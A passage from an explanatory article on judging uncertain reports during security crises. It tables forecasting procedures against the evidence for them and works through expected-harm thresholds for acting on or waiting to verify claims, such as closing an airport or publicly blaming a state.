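| Count origins | Laboratory tests on people and AI models, mostly with invented claims |
| Forecast the consequence separately | Follows from probability theory; no trial in a crisis |
| Set a time to recheck | Proposal; accurate forecasters do update often |
| Reverse on retraction | Follows from probability theory; researchers have begun to test AI models |
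| Trace origins outside the model | Metales and colleagues tested it in simulations and on real articles with inserted claims |
| Separate forecast per source | Lu and Zhang tested it by article, not by origin |
| Wider uncertainty when sources conflict | Lu and Zhang propose it without a test |
| Log and score claims | Proposal |

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on a real crisis as it happened.

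### Waiting and acting early

Whether to act on a probability depends on how bad each mistake would be. If an unnecessary action does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents *H* units, acting is better than doing nothing when the probability is above 1 / (1 + *H*). For example, if a collision with a drone would be 100 times as bad as closing an airport, closing it makes sense at any probability above about 1%. Many of the closures under this rule will be for false alarms.

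Publicly blaming a state is the opposite case, because a false accusation does serious harm and a true one loses little by coming a week later. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as an early true one does good, the threshold for accusing is 90%. Poland's government did not meet any such threshold when it showed the UN Security Council a house that a missile fired in Poland's defence had hit.

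Waiting for verification is often possible, but the delay does harm if the claim is true. Suppose that harm is 2 units and an unnecessary response again does 1 unit. At a 30% probability, the expected harm is 0.7 from acting at once and 0.6 from waiting, so waiting is slightly better. The two are equal at 33%. If a second report that is probably a copy raises the probability to 35%, that is barely enough to justify acting, and a forecaster could reasonably go either way. Someone who mistook the copy for independent corroboration would estimate 77% and conclude that waiting would do nearly seven times as much expected harm as acting.

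These calculations assume that acting on a false report only wastes effort. A military strike based on a false report could start a war, so the threshold for ordering one is close to certainty. Raising the alert level or moving aircraft out of range is easier to undo, though the other side may read it as preparation for an attack.

People making decisions that take years have the least reason to rely on the first night's reports. The Moscow Times reports that the Netherlands plans to spend up to €2.5 billion on mobile weapons platforms, an anti-drone cannon, and detection and jamming equipment. The Copenhagen police took nine months to finish their inquiry, which was far too slow for a forecaster but probably soon enough to inform a purchase of that size.
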